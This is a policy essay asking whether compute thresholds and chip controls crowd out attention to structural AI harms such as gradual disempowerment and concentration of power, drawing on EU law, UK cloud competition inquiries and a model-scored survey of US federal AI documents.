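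*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different way slow harm could end. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The paper's thought experiment, set in 2040, begins with manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

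A compute rule aimed at models with dangerous hacking abilities would help prevent the cyberattack. Society would still be fragile, but it would have avoided that particular collapse. Gradual disempowerment requires no such event, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that it can proceed while every AI system does what its owner asked.

Neither work criticises compute governance by name. Kulveit and colleagues come closest, saying in their introduction that misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including governance work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Their list doesn't include chip controls or training thresholds. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to give equal attention to how social harms compound, and proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. But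 the proposal also includes centralised oversight of advanced AI development as a complement.

The objection that compute thresholds overlook disempowerment is therefore an inference from these arguments, and neither paper makes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closer. It traces a path from AI displacing workers to people being unable to meet their basic needs, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to take place downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people. A compute threshold applies at an earlier stage, when a model is trained.

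### Ten million hiring decisions

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Of the 6 FLOP, about 2 go into calculating the model's output and 4 into working out how to adjust each parameter. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case only that fraction counts.)

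Two hypothetical models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, can fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The first has 70 billion parameters, so its training takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The second has 400 billion parameters and needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the threshold. A model trained on this much data reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

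The developer of the larger model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. As Heim and Koessler explain, the developer may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The developer of the smaller model has none of these duties unless the Commission designates the model on other grounds.

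Suppose an employer uses one of the models to screen a hundred job applicants, while a recruitment platform uses it to screen ten million. The platform's use could shape a whole labour market. If the model undervalues people who took time off to raise children, every firm that uses the platform will reject them for the same reason. But the model's training compute is the same in both cases, so its legal class doesn't change.

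Counting the compute used to run the model as well would hardly help. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because the parameters don't have to be adjusted. If each application takes 5,000 tokens, for a CV, a job description and a short assessment, the numbers are as follows.

| | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
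| Above the EU line? | No | Yes |
| Compute for 100 decisions | 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Compute for 10 million decisions | 7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Those 10 million as a share of training compute | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ten million hiring decisions, each affecting someone's livelihood, add a tenth of one percent to the total computation. The social importance of a use has little to do with how much computation it takes, and a video generator could easily use more for entertainment. A regulator who wants to know how widely a system is used in hiring has to count applicants or employers.

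Heim and Koessler point out that more capable models tend to attract more users and more reliance, so training compute is a rough guide to how many people a model's faults will reach. They also note that the European Commission may designate a model below the compute threshold based on criteria that include its number of users. EU law could therefore cover a small but very popular model, but the Commission would have to decide to designate it, whereas the compute presumption applies automatically.

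### Gains outside the base model

A different criticism is that thresholds are getting worse at finding dangerous models, which is what they are meant to do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version of the case in *Position*. They work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one of them, Allan Dafoe, helped to popularise the idea of structural risk in 2019. They argue that "model-level governance", meaning measures based on a model's capabilities, which are mostly tested before release, works less well when capability comes from improvements made outside the base model.

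Such gains can come from inference, the computation a model uses while it answers. With more inference compute, the small open model Qwen3-4B performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. At the 15 trillion tokens of the earlier example, a model with 4 billion parameters would take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about one twenty-eighth of the EU threshold. But OpenAI sold o3-mini as a small, cheap model, so the result doesn't show a tiny model matching the most advanced ones. In a stronger example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

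Developers can also build a system around a model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Governments may add assets the original developer lacked, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Heim and Koessler allowed for some of this in 2024, citing estimates that improvements after training could help as much as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, but they doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of scaling.

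Goemans and colleagues worry about extra inference and add-on systems mostly because malicious actors, such as hackers, could exploit them. A regulator who followed their advice exactly might get much better at finding dangerous hacking systems but be no better informed about wages. The exception is diffusion effects, their term for the combined results of many AI systems in wide use. If most employers rely on one or two models, a subtle flaw in one model can affect many employers at once. If automated agents trade with one another across financial markets, one failure can set off others. No test of a single model before release would reveal these risks, which are structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

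Applying the argument to compute thresholds requires a further inference. Goemans and colleagues count export controls on chips as governance outside the model level, so their criticism doesn't apply to a large part of compute governance. They also suggest that cloud companies might watch for suspicious patterns in customers' compute use, though they acknowledge major legal and technical obstacles. They want to complement model-level governance rather than replace it, partly because the most impressive systems still rely on models at or near the frontier.

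The paper's list of complements ranges from oversight of whole companies to "societal resilience", or helping communities withstand and recover from shocks. Some of this would also help address structural risk, since it includes studying how AI spreads through society. The paper also raises the objection that developing many kinds of governance too early could spread resources thin. This reverses the crowding-out argument, because work on compute and models could be what loses resources.

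### The first-filter defence

Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, and they concede most of what critics say about compute as a measure of risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, predictive accuracy with capability, and capability with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect. They therefore want capability tests, not the threshold, to determine which safeguards a developer must ultimately adopt. They reply that Hooker's critique lacks nuance about what thresholds are for.

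Other laws also use crude numbers as triggers. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, including a duty to assess the systemic risks of their services. The example supports Heim and Koessler's point about filters, but it also shows that a legislator can choose reach as the trigger. Heim and Koessler consider a trigger based on user numbers for AI and reject it as a first filter because nobody knows the number before release. This is a good reason if the danger is a model that could help to build a weapon on its first day, but a poor one for harms that take years and grow with the number of users, since the regulator would have time to count users.

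They attribute bias in hiring, education and public services largely to how people apply a model, so they want rules triggered by the type of use, in addition to any rules for the model. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with models of any size, so duties to address them should apply to all general-purpose models. Liability and criminal law shouldn't depend on compute either. The EU's AI Act includes both use-based rules and duties on all general-purpose models, although the EU has since delayed many of the duties on high-risk uses.

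This is a strong reply to critics who worry about biased software. It is a weaker reply to concerns about gradual disempowerment, because rules on particular uses of AI have a similar gap. An inspector checks whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly. Every tool on the market could pass that check even if together they replaced most of the people who worked in recruitment. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that act on the tax system, the courts and elections, which an inspection of a single product does not cover.

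Heim and Koessler say that regulators should consider society's vulnerability when setting a threshold, since stable and well-resourced institutions can absorb more harm from AI. This treats institutions as protection against dangerous models. Kulveit and colleagues count institutions among the things that AI damages, so if a threshold assumes that institutions are strong, that assumption might stop being true.

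### When a blind spot becomes crowding out

A compute threshold that doesn't cover labour markets leaves a gap, as every rule does. The threshold crowds out other work only if it stopped somebody from writing a rule on labour markets, or a stronger one. Speed limits do nothing about drunk driving, for example, but nobody says they crowd out breath tests, because legislators passed both.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how this might happen. It argues that safety work underrates harms that build up through repeated use, because vivid catastrophes are easier to picture, slow changes in people are harder to blame on AI, and nobody has agreed on what to measure or for how long. An organisation that treats what it can easily count as a complete account of safety then stops looking for other harms. This "trajectory neglect" is a thesis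 in a position paper, not a finding. The paper is mainly about chatbots that flatter or manipulate their users, but training compute is about as easy to count as anything in AI policy, so the reasoning applies there too.

Heim and Koessler provide a way to make the crowding-out claim precise, though they didn't intend to. They say that policymakers have to answer five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, where to set the threshold and what to require above it. Policymakers who follow this order choose the risks before they choose compute as the measure, so that choice can't affect which risks the law addresses. But a legislator might start with compute because it is convenient, and then keep only the risks that it tracks. The law would then leave out slow harms, even though nobody had judged them unimportant.

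A critic would need drafts or minutes to show that the drafters dropped a structural risk because compute didn't capture it. A final text that leaves the risk out is weaker evidence, since the drafters may have thought another law covered it or may never have considered it.

### What the EU counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act pairs a compute threshold with a broad-sounding term, "systemic risk". Article 3 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this risk partly by its effects, which include actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", if the harm can spread widely through products built on the model. A serious loss of human influence over the economy or the state would surely count as harm to society as a whole.

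But the same definition covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a cheap model can screen job applicants as well as the best one can, the harm from automated screening isn't specific to advanced capabilities, however many people it affects. It would arguably fall outside the definition even if the platform used the best model. This restriction comes from tying systemic risk to capability, so replacing the 10²⁵ figure with a perfect test of capability would not close the gap.

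The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns the definition into tasks. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
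- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this definition, because it could happen even if every model followed instructions. Harmful manipulation is closer to a structural concern, and the Code connects it with damage to democratic processes. But it covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, not the slower change in which a government stops needing its voters.

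Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using five broad types that follow the Act's definition and include risks to society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. Developers must consider such risks but can decide whether any of them is a systemic risk of their own model, which they cannot do for the four named risks.

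Structural harms therefore have a place in the EU's rules for the largest models, but a weaker one than weapons or cyberattacks. This is because of the Code's list of what developers must assess, not the compute threshold. The threshold only determines which developers have to carry out an assessment, so the Code's drafters could have made concentration of power a fifth compulsory item without changing it. They may have left it optional because they were thinking about catastrophes or because nobody has a reliable test for it, but we can't tell which from the final text.

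A fifth item might not have achieved much anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through the choices of thousands of firms and agencies, most of which never train a model. A developer could study its own model before release and correctly find nothing in it that concentrates power, and people could still lose influence through those choices.

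## How compute oversight could support institutional remedies

Defenders of compute governance argue that oversight of chips, data centres and cloud accounts can give other public bodies information and leverage they now lack. Work on compute could then add to work on structural risk instead of replacing it. Defenders can hold this view while conceding that a regulator cannot learn anything about wages or monopoly from a training-compute threshold. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest version of this case, naming fair access to AI alongside public safety as a goal that compute policy could serve.

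### What compute controls are for

Sastry and colleagues call compute "not the whole story of AI governance" partly because some dangerous systems need little of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A regulator who watches only the largest training runs would miss a harmful system trained with that little compute.

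Sastry and colleagues also recommend keeping compute-based controls for risks that justify acting before harm occurs. Governments usually deal with harm after it happens, through taxes, fines and other penalties. Restricting an activity in advance makes sense when the harm would be so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards, as with many catastrophes and threats to national security.

Taken literally, this limit rules out using such controls against most structural harms, since a monopolist can pay a fine and a government can compensate workers who lose their jobs. But it applies only to controls, such as refusing someone chips. Reporting duties and grants of computing time don't stop anyone from doing anything, so they need less justification. Most of the case for using compute to support other institutions depends on these milder measures.

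Such a measure helps only if somebody collects the information or provides the computing time, it reaches a body with power over the structural problem, and that body acts.

### Chip records for a competition authority

Executive Order 14110 briefly required companies to give the US government some of the information a competition authority would need. Until the order was revoked, companies had to report the location and computing power of each of their large computing clusters. Sastry and colleagues describe an international chip register, which would add a record of every chip transfer, and reports from cloud companies, which would add the names of their largest customers.

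The best public substitute is *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI calculates from these data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Competition authorities often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares. It reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and the US Department of Justice treats anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Suppose four firms own 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's AI chips. The index is

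40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If the largest firm bought the smallest, the index would rise to 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. An authority with reliable chip records could use this jump as a reason to examine the deal.

But the firms that use chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI, and rent the rest from cloud companies. An AI developer in the invented country might own no chips but rent three quarters of Firm A's and half of Firm B's.

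| | Share owned | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40% | 10% |
| Firm B | 30% | 15% |
| Firm C | 20% | 20% |
| Firm D | 10% | 10% |
| AI developer | 0% | 45% |
| Index | 3,000 | 2,850 |

The country's AI compute looks slightly less concentrated when measured by use rather than ownership, but one company runs nearly half of the country's AI computation and doesn't appear in the ownership records. The authority would need the cloud companies' customer reports to find that company.

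Neither column contains information about jobs. The index would be 3,000 whether the chips replaced a fifth of the country's office workers or recommended videos to them. The index also doesn't measure dependence. Firm D, the smallest owner, might run the software for every hospital and tax office, and its failure would then do more damage than Firm A's. It doesn't measure political influence either, because the four firms could lobby together against a new labour law however they divide the chips.

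The index also depends on which market the authority chooses. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each have about 40% of the British cloud market and Google has 10%, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*. Those three shares alone give 3,300. Worldwide, the same companies have 28%, 21% and 14%, according to figures in UA.News' *EU prepares to designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*. Those shares give only 1,421, so smaller firms would have to add nearly 400 points to take the world market above the American threshold. Meta is one of the largest owners of AI chips but has no cloud business, so its chip holdings are little help in measuring competition in either market.

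Britain has already tried the later steps of the chain. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market and published a 600-page report in July 2025. The CMA found that high building costs kept out new competitors, that fees for moving data discouraged customers from leaving, and that Microsoft charged more for its software on rivals' clouds than on its own (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). The report recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them, but in March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary promises instead.

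The CMA established all this through an ordinary market investigation, so a chip register would probably not have changed the outcome. The process failed when the CMA had to decide whether to act. Kirkwood mentions concerns about the CMA's independence since Doug Gurr, formerly of Amazon, became its chair. The CMA's antitrust and cartel teams had also lost 20–30% of their staff, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026), a commentary by a law firm that represents companies before regulators.

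Despite the promises, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software, which also covers the AI assistants Microsoft builds into workplace tools. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

Chip records would be more useful for showing what cloud revenue doesn't, such as how many chips a company keeps for its own AI work. But Sastry and colleagues warn that a database of everyone's computing power would attract spies, and that staff who move from the regulator to a company could take secrets with them. They therefore want to limit who can read the reports. Unless the law made an exception, that limit could prevent a safety regulator from sharing its records with the competition authority.

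### Public compute for universities and public bodies

Universities and charities often can't outbid companies for computing time, so governments give it to them. Sastry and colleagues cite the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers time on government-owned supercomputers. In principle, these researchers could check companies' claims about their systems or study how AI is changing work.

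Much of that research needs few chips. In the earlier hiring example, a model with 70 billion parameters screened ten million job applicants. A university could repeat all of those decisions in a week with just over 120 Nvidia A100s, assuming the chips run at a realistic 30% of their rated speed. It would struggle to get the recruitment platform's model and the applicants' records, for which it needs a legal right of access.

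Public compute matters much more to a government that wants to build its own model to avoid depending on a supplier. Training that same 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would occupy more than 2,000 A100s for a year at the same speed. If the government rents them from the usual cloud companies, it will depend on those companies instead. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS already appear to be the largest cloud suppliers to the British public sector.

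Sastry and colleagues themselves point out that computing time is useless without people who know how to use it, and that many economists would rather give recipients money and let them decide what to buy. They add that subsidised projects can be reckless too, so they need oversight like any other project.

Another proposal is to share compute between countries. Many poorer countries don't yet have the electricity, water and expertise that large data centres need, and building the data centres would take years. In the meantime, governments could reserve part of the existing capacity for those countries at a reduced price. This would address a structural problem directly, since access to compute affects which countries share in the wealth and power that AI creates.

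Whether public compute helps with the other structural problems depends on the grant conditions, because a university that receives a million chip-hours may otherwise use them all to make better chatbots.

### Conditions on large users

Cloud companies can refuse to rent out chips, so Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer planning a very large deployment might have to submit an independent audit before renting them. They would have the law set the conditions, because a cloud company loses money whenever it turns a customer away.

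A labour ministry could borrow the idea, though Sastry and colleagues don't propose this. Anyone wanting to run an AI service above a certain size would first have to consult the workers it might replace. The ministry would receive the customer's name, the number of chip-hours and a record of the consultation, and it could order the cloud company to suspend a customer who had lied.

The condition would rarely apply to employers, however. The recruitment platform in the example needs about 120 chips for a week, so no sensible definition of a large compute user would include it. The condition would instead apply to AI developers, who don't know which of their customers' workers will lose their jobs. Suspension would also be a clumsy penalty, because if the ministry cut off a popular service over a labour dispute, every business that relied on it would suffer too.

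Smaller models make the problem worse. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that regulators have planned around large, visible computing clusters, while researchers keep finding ways to get similar performance from models that run on modest hardware. A rule enforced through the big cloud companies does not reach a firm that runs such a model on its own computers.

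The conditions now under discussion in the United States mostly concern electricity and the environment. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 50-megawatt site could run somewhat fewer than 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, based on the power draw that Sastry and colleagues give. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would require data centres to meet efficiency and sustainability standards to receive tax benefits, and a House bill that would charge data centres the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need.

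These bills show that legislators can attach public duties to compute for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. But a labour ministry couldn't learn from an annual report on water and emissions who had used the data centre or what for.

### What is already in force

Most remedies that combine compute with institutional reform are still proposals. The table shows their status in late 2026, except for the entry on public computing time, which comes from Sastry and colleagues' account of early 2024.

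| | In operation | Proposed or pending |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Competition inquiries into cloud markets; Epoch AI's unofficial estimates of chip ownership | An international chip register; location tracking for exported chips; yearly environmental reports from large data centres |
| Allocation | Public computing time for researchers | Cloud capacity reserved for poorer countries |
| Enforcement | Voluntary promises by AWS and Microsoft in Britain | Binding rules on Microsoft's software in Britain and on both companies' clouds in the EU; tax conditions for American data centres; audits before large cloud jobs |

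Of the proposals for monitoring chips, location tracking has advanced furthest. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee approved it in 2026 and that the Senate included a version in its annual defence bill. The tracking is meant to stop chip smuggling to China, so the records would go to export officials, and a competition authority might never see them.

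The EU is closer to acting on concentration. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* reports that the European Commission intends to bring AWS and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant technology platforms. The companies would then have six months to make their services work with competitors' and to stop locking customers in. The Commission had not made a final decision when UA.News reported on the plan. From 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, will abolish fees for switching cloud providers, and Kirkwood notes that large providers have already cut their fees in response.

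The measures already in operation came mostly from competition law and science funding. They show that governments can treat compute as a structural issue, which is evidence against the idea that focusing on chips must limit policy to catastrophic risk. But they give little support to the stronger claim that thresholds and chip controls designed for catastrophic risk will help other institutions, because none of the measures relies on information from those thresholds or controls.

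### Buying time

Another argument for compute governance is that slowing AI down would give institutions time to adapt. Parliaments could reform taxes, schools could change what they teach, and courts could work out who is liable for an AI system's mistakes. Sastry and colleagues mention an unprepared society as one possible reason to slow development, alongside the danger that AI companies can't protect their models from theft.

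The simplest method would be an annual quota on AI chip production. Sastry and colleagues point out that this would raise prices and hurt those who already struggle to afford compute. A more flexible design is a compute reserve, in which governments buy most of the best new chips and release them at a pace they think safe. In one illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If AI is advancing too fast for society to adapt, the reserve fills only half of each order and keeps the rest until at least the next review.

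Holding back half of AI chip orders for six months would delay growth in the world's stock of chips by less than six months. If the stock would otherwise double every year, it would grow by 41% in six months. With half of the orders held back, it would grow by about 21%, a level it would otherwise have reached in a little more than three months. The delay would therefore be a little under three months. At that rate, a one-year delay would take more than two years of restraint.

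Better algorithms would let developers do more with the chips they had. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every 8.4 months, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, even if governments completely froze the supply of chips for two years, developers could end up with the equivalent of about seven times as much compute (4 to 23 times, over that range). That probably overstates the gain, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so a freeze would slow them down too.

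A slowdown of this kind also does little to limit the spread of existing AI. Employers could go on replacing staff with last year's models, since a reserve holds back new chips but leaves existing ones in use. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so much AI activity takes place outside the companies that a slowdown is meant to restrain. Slowing the frontier gives more time to prepare for what future models will be able to do, but it may give almost no extra time to deal with how quickly firms adopt the models they can already rent.

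Sastry and colleagues offer no evidence that institutions would use the time well, but their reserve includes a mechanism that might help. The reserve could publish measures of safety and social resilience that companies and governments would have to improve before it released more chips. A finance minister who wanted faster growth would then have a reason to fix the unemployment system first, though the minister might find it easier to lobby for looser measures.

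The British cloud inquiry is a discouraging precedent. The communications regulator began looking at the market in 2022, and nearly four years later the result was a set of voluntary promises. During the last two of those years, the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five largest companies rose by eight percentage points. More time alone may not have produced a stronger remedy, because by July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority had its evidence and the legal authority to act, yet chose not to use its strongest power over the cloud.

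Much of the recent political support for slowing compute growth has other motives. Crowell & Moring report that American voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause on AI development. But the data centre bills that Crowell & Moring expect Congress to consider deal with energy and the environment. Voters who want lower electricity bills may slow compute growth without anyone having a plan for labour law or the courts.

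The time-to-adapt argument also conflicts with the limit that Sastry and colleagues place on compute controls. Under that limit, governments should not restrict chips in advance to protect jobs if they can compensate people for job losses afterwards. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because people who have lost their influence over the state may no longer be able to make it compensate them, so waiting for the harm before acting would be a mistake. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues, if persuasive, is therefore a reason to accept restrictions in advance, while concern about temporary unemployment alone is not.

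### When control of compute concentrates power

The compute reserve also illustrates the most serious objection to the defenders' case. In the invented country, four firms owned all the chips and the index stood at 3,000. If a government reserve bought every new chip and decided who got it, the index for control over new chips would be 10,000. A policy meant to protect people from concentrated power would concentrate it further, in a state that might also tax AI companies heavily and need its citizens less.

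Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may capture the regulator and use it against their competitors, and that governments with central control have often suppressed dissent and made poor economic decisions. The wrong people could gain control of a remote switch that turns off chips. Requiring several parties to approve a training run could divide power, but it would also give each party a veto over progress that everyone else wanted.

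They weigh these dangers against control over computation, which they describe as "fairly widely distributed" in early 2024, though they acknowledge that chip manufacturing and large data centres are extremely concentrated. That description fits computers in general better than AI chips. Five companies own 71% of AI compute, so leaving things alone would also leave power concentrated. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* explains that this is likely to persist because owners normally restrict access to a resource that is easy to measure and withhold. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes how established companies could put pressure on new laboratories by controlling compute and signing exclusive supply deals.

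Spreading compute widely isn't automatically safe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that wide access raises the question of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities. It argues that the consequences of either concentrated or wide access depend partly on whether people can hold those in charge to account and challenge their decisions. This accountability is a better test of safety than the number of owners. A public agency whose decisions a court can overturn may be less dangerous than a private company that answers to nobody outside it, and a secretive agency may be worse than four competing firms.

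Sastry and colleagues offer five safeguards:

- Leave small-scale computing and ordinary chips alone. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, so most people would never come under the rules.
- Protect privacy. New techniques might let a regulator learn only whether a company had complied, without seeing its data.
- Use controls only for risks that justify action in advance.
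- Review the thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write limits on the regulator into law, including what it may ask for, and add judicial review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

The exemption for small-scale computing protects individuals and most universities well. It does nothing about the relationship between a government and the few companies that remain under the rules, where capture would happen. The legal limits do address capture, but they work only while courts and legislatures are independent enough to enforce them. None of the five measures would reduce the existing concentration among private owners, so a government that adopted them all would still need a competition authority willing to act.

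An annual review is also a weak check on the regulator's own powers, because those powers continue unless someone acts to remove them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which proposes ways to divide power between states, companies and AI systems, recommends expiry dates on any decision-making authority given to AI, and independent oversight bodies that can compel evidence. Legislators could set a similar expiry date for a compute reserve, which would then have to sell its chips and close unless they voted to keep it.

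## Which risks AI policy documents cover

One way to look for crowding out is to count the risks that appear in official documents, since legislators and officials put their priorities in writing. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts them in 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These include laws, regulations, executive orders and bills that Congress never passed. The count covers AI policy in general and gives no separate total for compute rules.

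### How a language model scored the documents

The documents come from AGORA, run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Initiative used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score each document on 24 kinds of risk. A document gets "minimal coverage" if it has no more than a few sentences on a risk and describes no specific measures against it. "Good coverage" usually takes at least a paragraph, with explicit measures and clear procedures.

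For example, a bill that listed job losses among its reasons but did nothing about them would be rated as having minimal coverage, while one that required employers to report automated jobs to the labour department every quarter would probably be rated as good. The score measures detail, so a detailed but useless rule could also get a good rating.

According to CSET, the team chose Claude after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that Claude tends to find coverage where a document only uses governance language. The Initiative published its map of the documents while its fuller validation study was still under way, so small differences between the counts mean little.

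### Structural risks are rare, and so is misaligned AI

The table gives the results for 13 of the 24 risks. "Mentions" includes both minimal and good coverage, and the percentages are shares of all 684 documents.

| Risk | Mentions | Share | Good coverage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 10.7% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 15.6% |
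| Unreliable AI | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 10.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 6.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 5.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 7.0% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 5.4% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 2.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 1.5% |
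| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 1.0% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0.0% |

The table's counts for cyberattacks and weapons may be wrong, because Hung and colleagues appear to have swapped the descriptions of that risk and of fraud in their appendix. The table assigns the counts by the names of the risks. If the counts belong to the descriptions instead, cyberattacks and weapons have 160 mentions and 62 cases of good coverage.

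The bottom of the table supports critics of the focus on catastrophe. Concentration of power, inequality and devaluation of human effort (AI undercutting work that people make a living from, such as art or coding) are all clearly structural risks. At most 73 documents mention any of the three, and at most 8 cover any of them well. At least 48 documents, six times as many, cover dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks and weapons well. Including loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual disempowerment, would raise the number of documents that cover structural risks well to at most 24, still no more than half as many.

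But AI pursuing its own goals, the danger behind many warnings about human extinction, gets only slightly more coverage than inequality, with 38 mentions to 36 and 10 cases of good coverage to 7. If fear of losing control of AI had taken over federal policy, we would expect both counts to be much higher. Almost as many documents give good coverage to discrimination as to dangerous capabilities, and slightly more give it to privacy. Federal documents therefore do include the harms that AI ethics researchers have written about for years, though most don't cover them well either.

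The most covered risks are security, governance failure and reliability. An early version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the language model was too poor at identifying "governance failure" for it to be ranked among the most covered risks. Hung and colleagues state a stricter rule, under which a document must describe how oversight might fail and setting up oversight is not enough. It is hard to know whether the model applied this rule reliably.

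The "competitive dynamics" category covers races between companies or states that push them to release unsafe systems, which is a structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term. More than a third of the documents mention it, twice as many as mention dangerous capabilities. If it counts as structural, federal documents mention structural risk often, though usually without much detail. Hung and colleagues separate it from the other socioeconomic risks because it is more closely tied to the safety of AI systems. Because the model tends to overreport coverage, some of the mentions may come from bills that aim only to keep the United States ahead of China.

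The same documents have scores for 14 sectors of the economy and government. National security has 415 mentions and good coverage in 282 documents, and the rest of public administration has 392 and 269. Health care and social assistance has good coverage in 67 documents, and finance and insurance in 36. Much of this writing is evidently about defence and the government's own work. National security is therefore a more plausible rival for attention than human extinction. The national security category may include a good deal of compute policy, but the sector scores don't separate chip controls from military logistics, for example.

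### Why some risks get so little detail

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks such as inequality and concentration of power raise questions about values and who should get what, on which the main parties rarely agree. These risks are also hard to assess because they affect so many people. Risks that fit an existing area of regulation, such as privacy or system security, are easier to write about. A drafter can borrow from an earlier privacy law, but there is no standard clause for preventing AI from reducing voters' influence.

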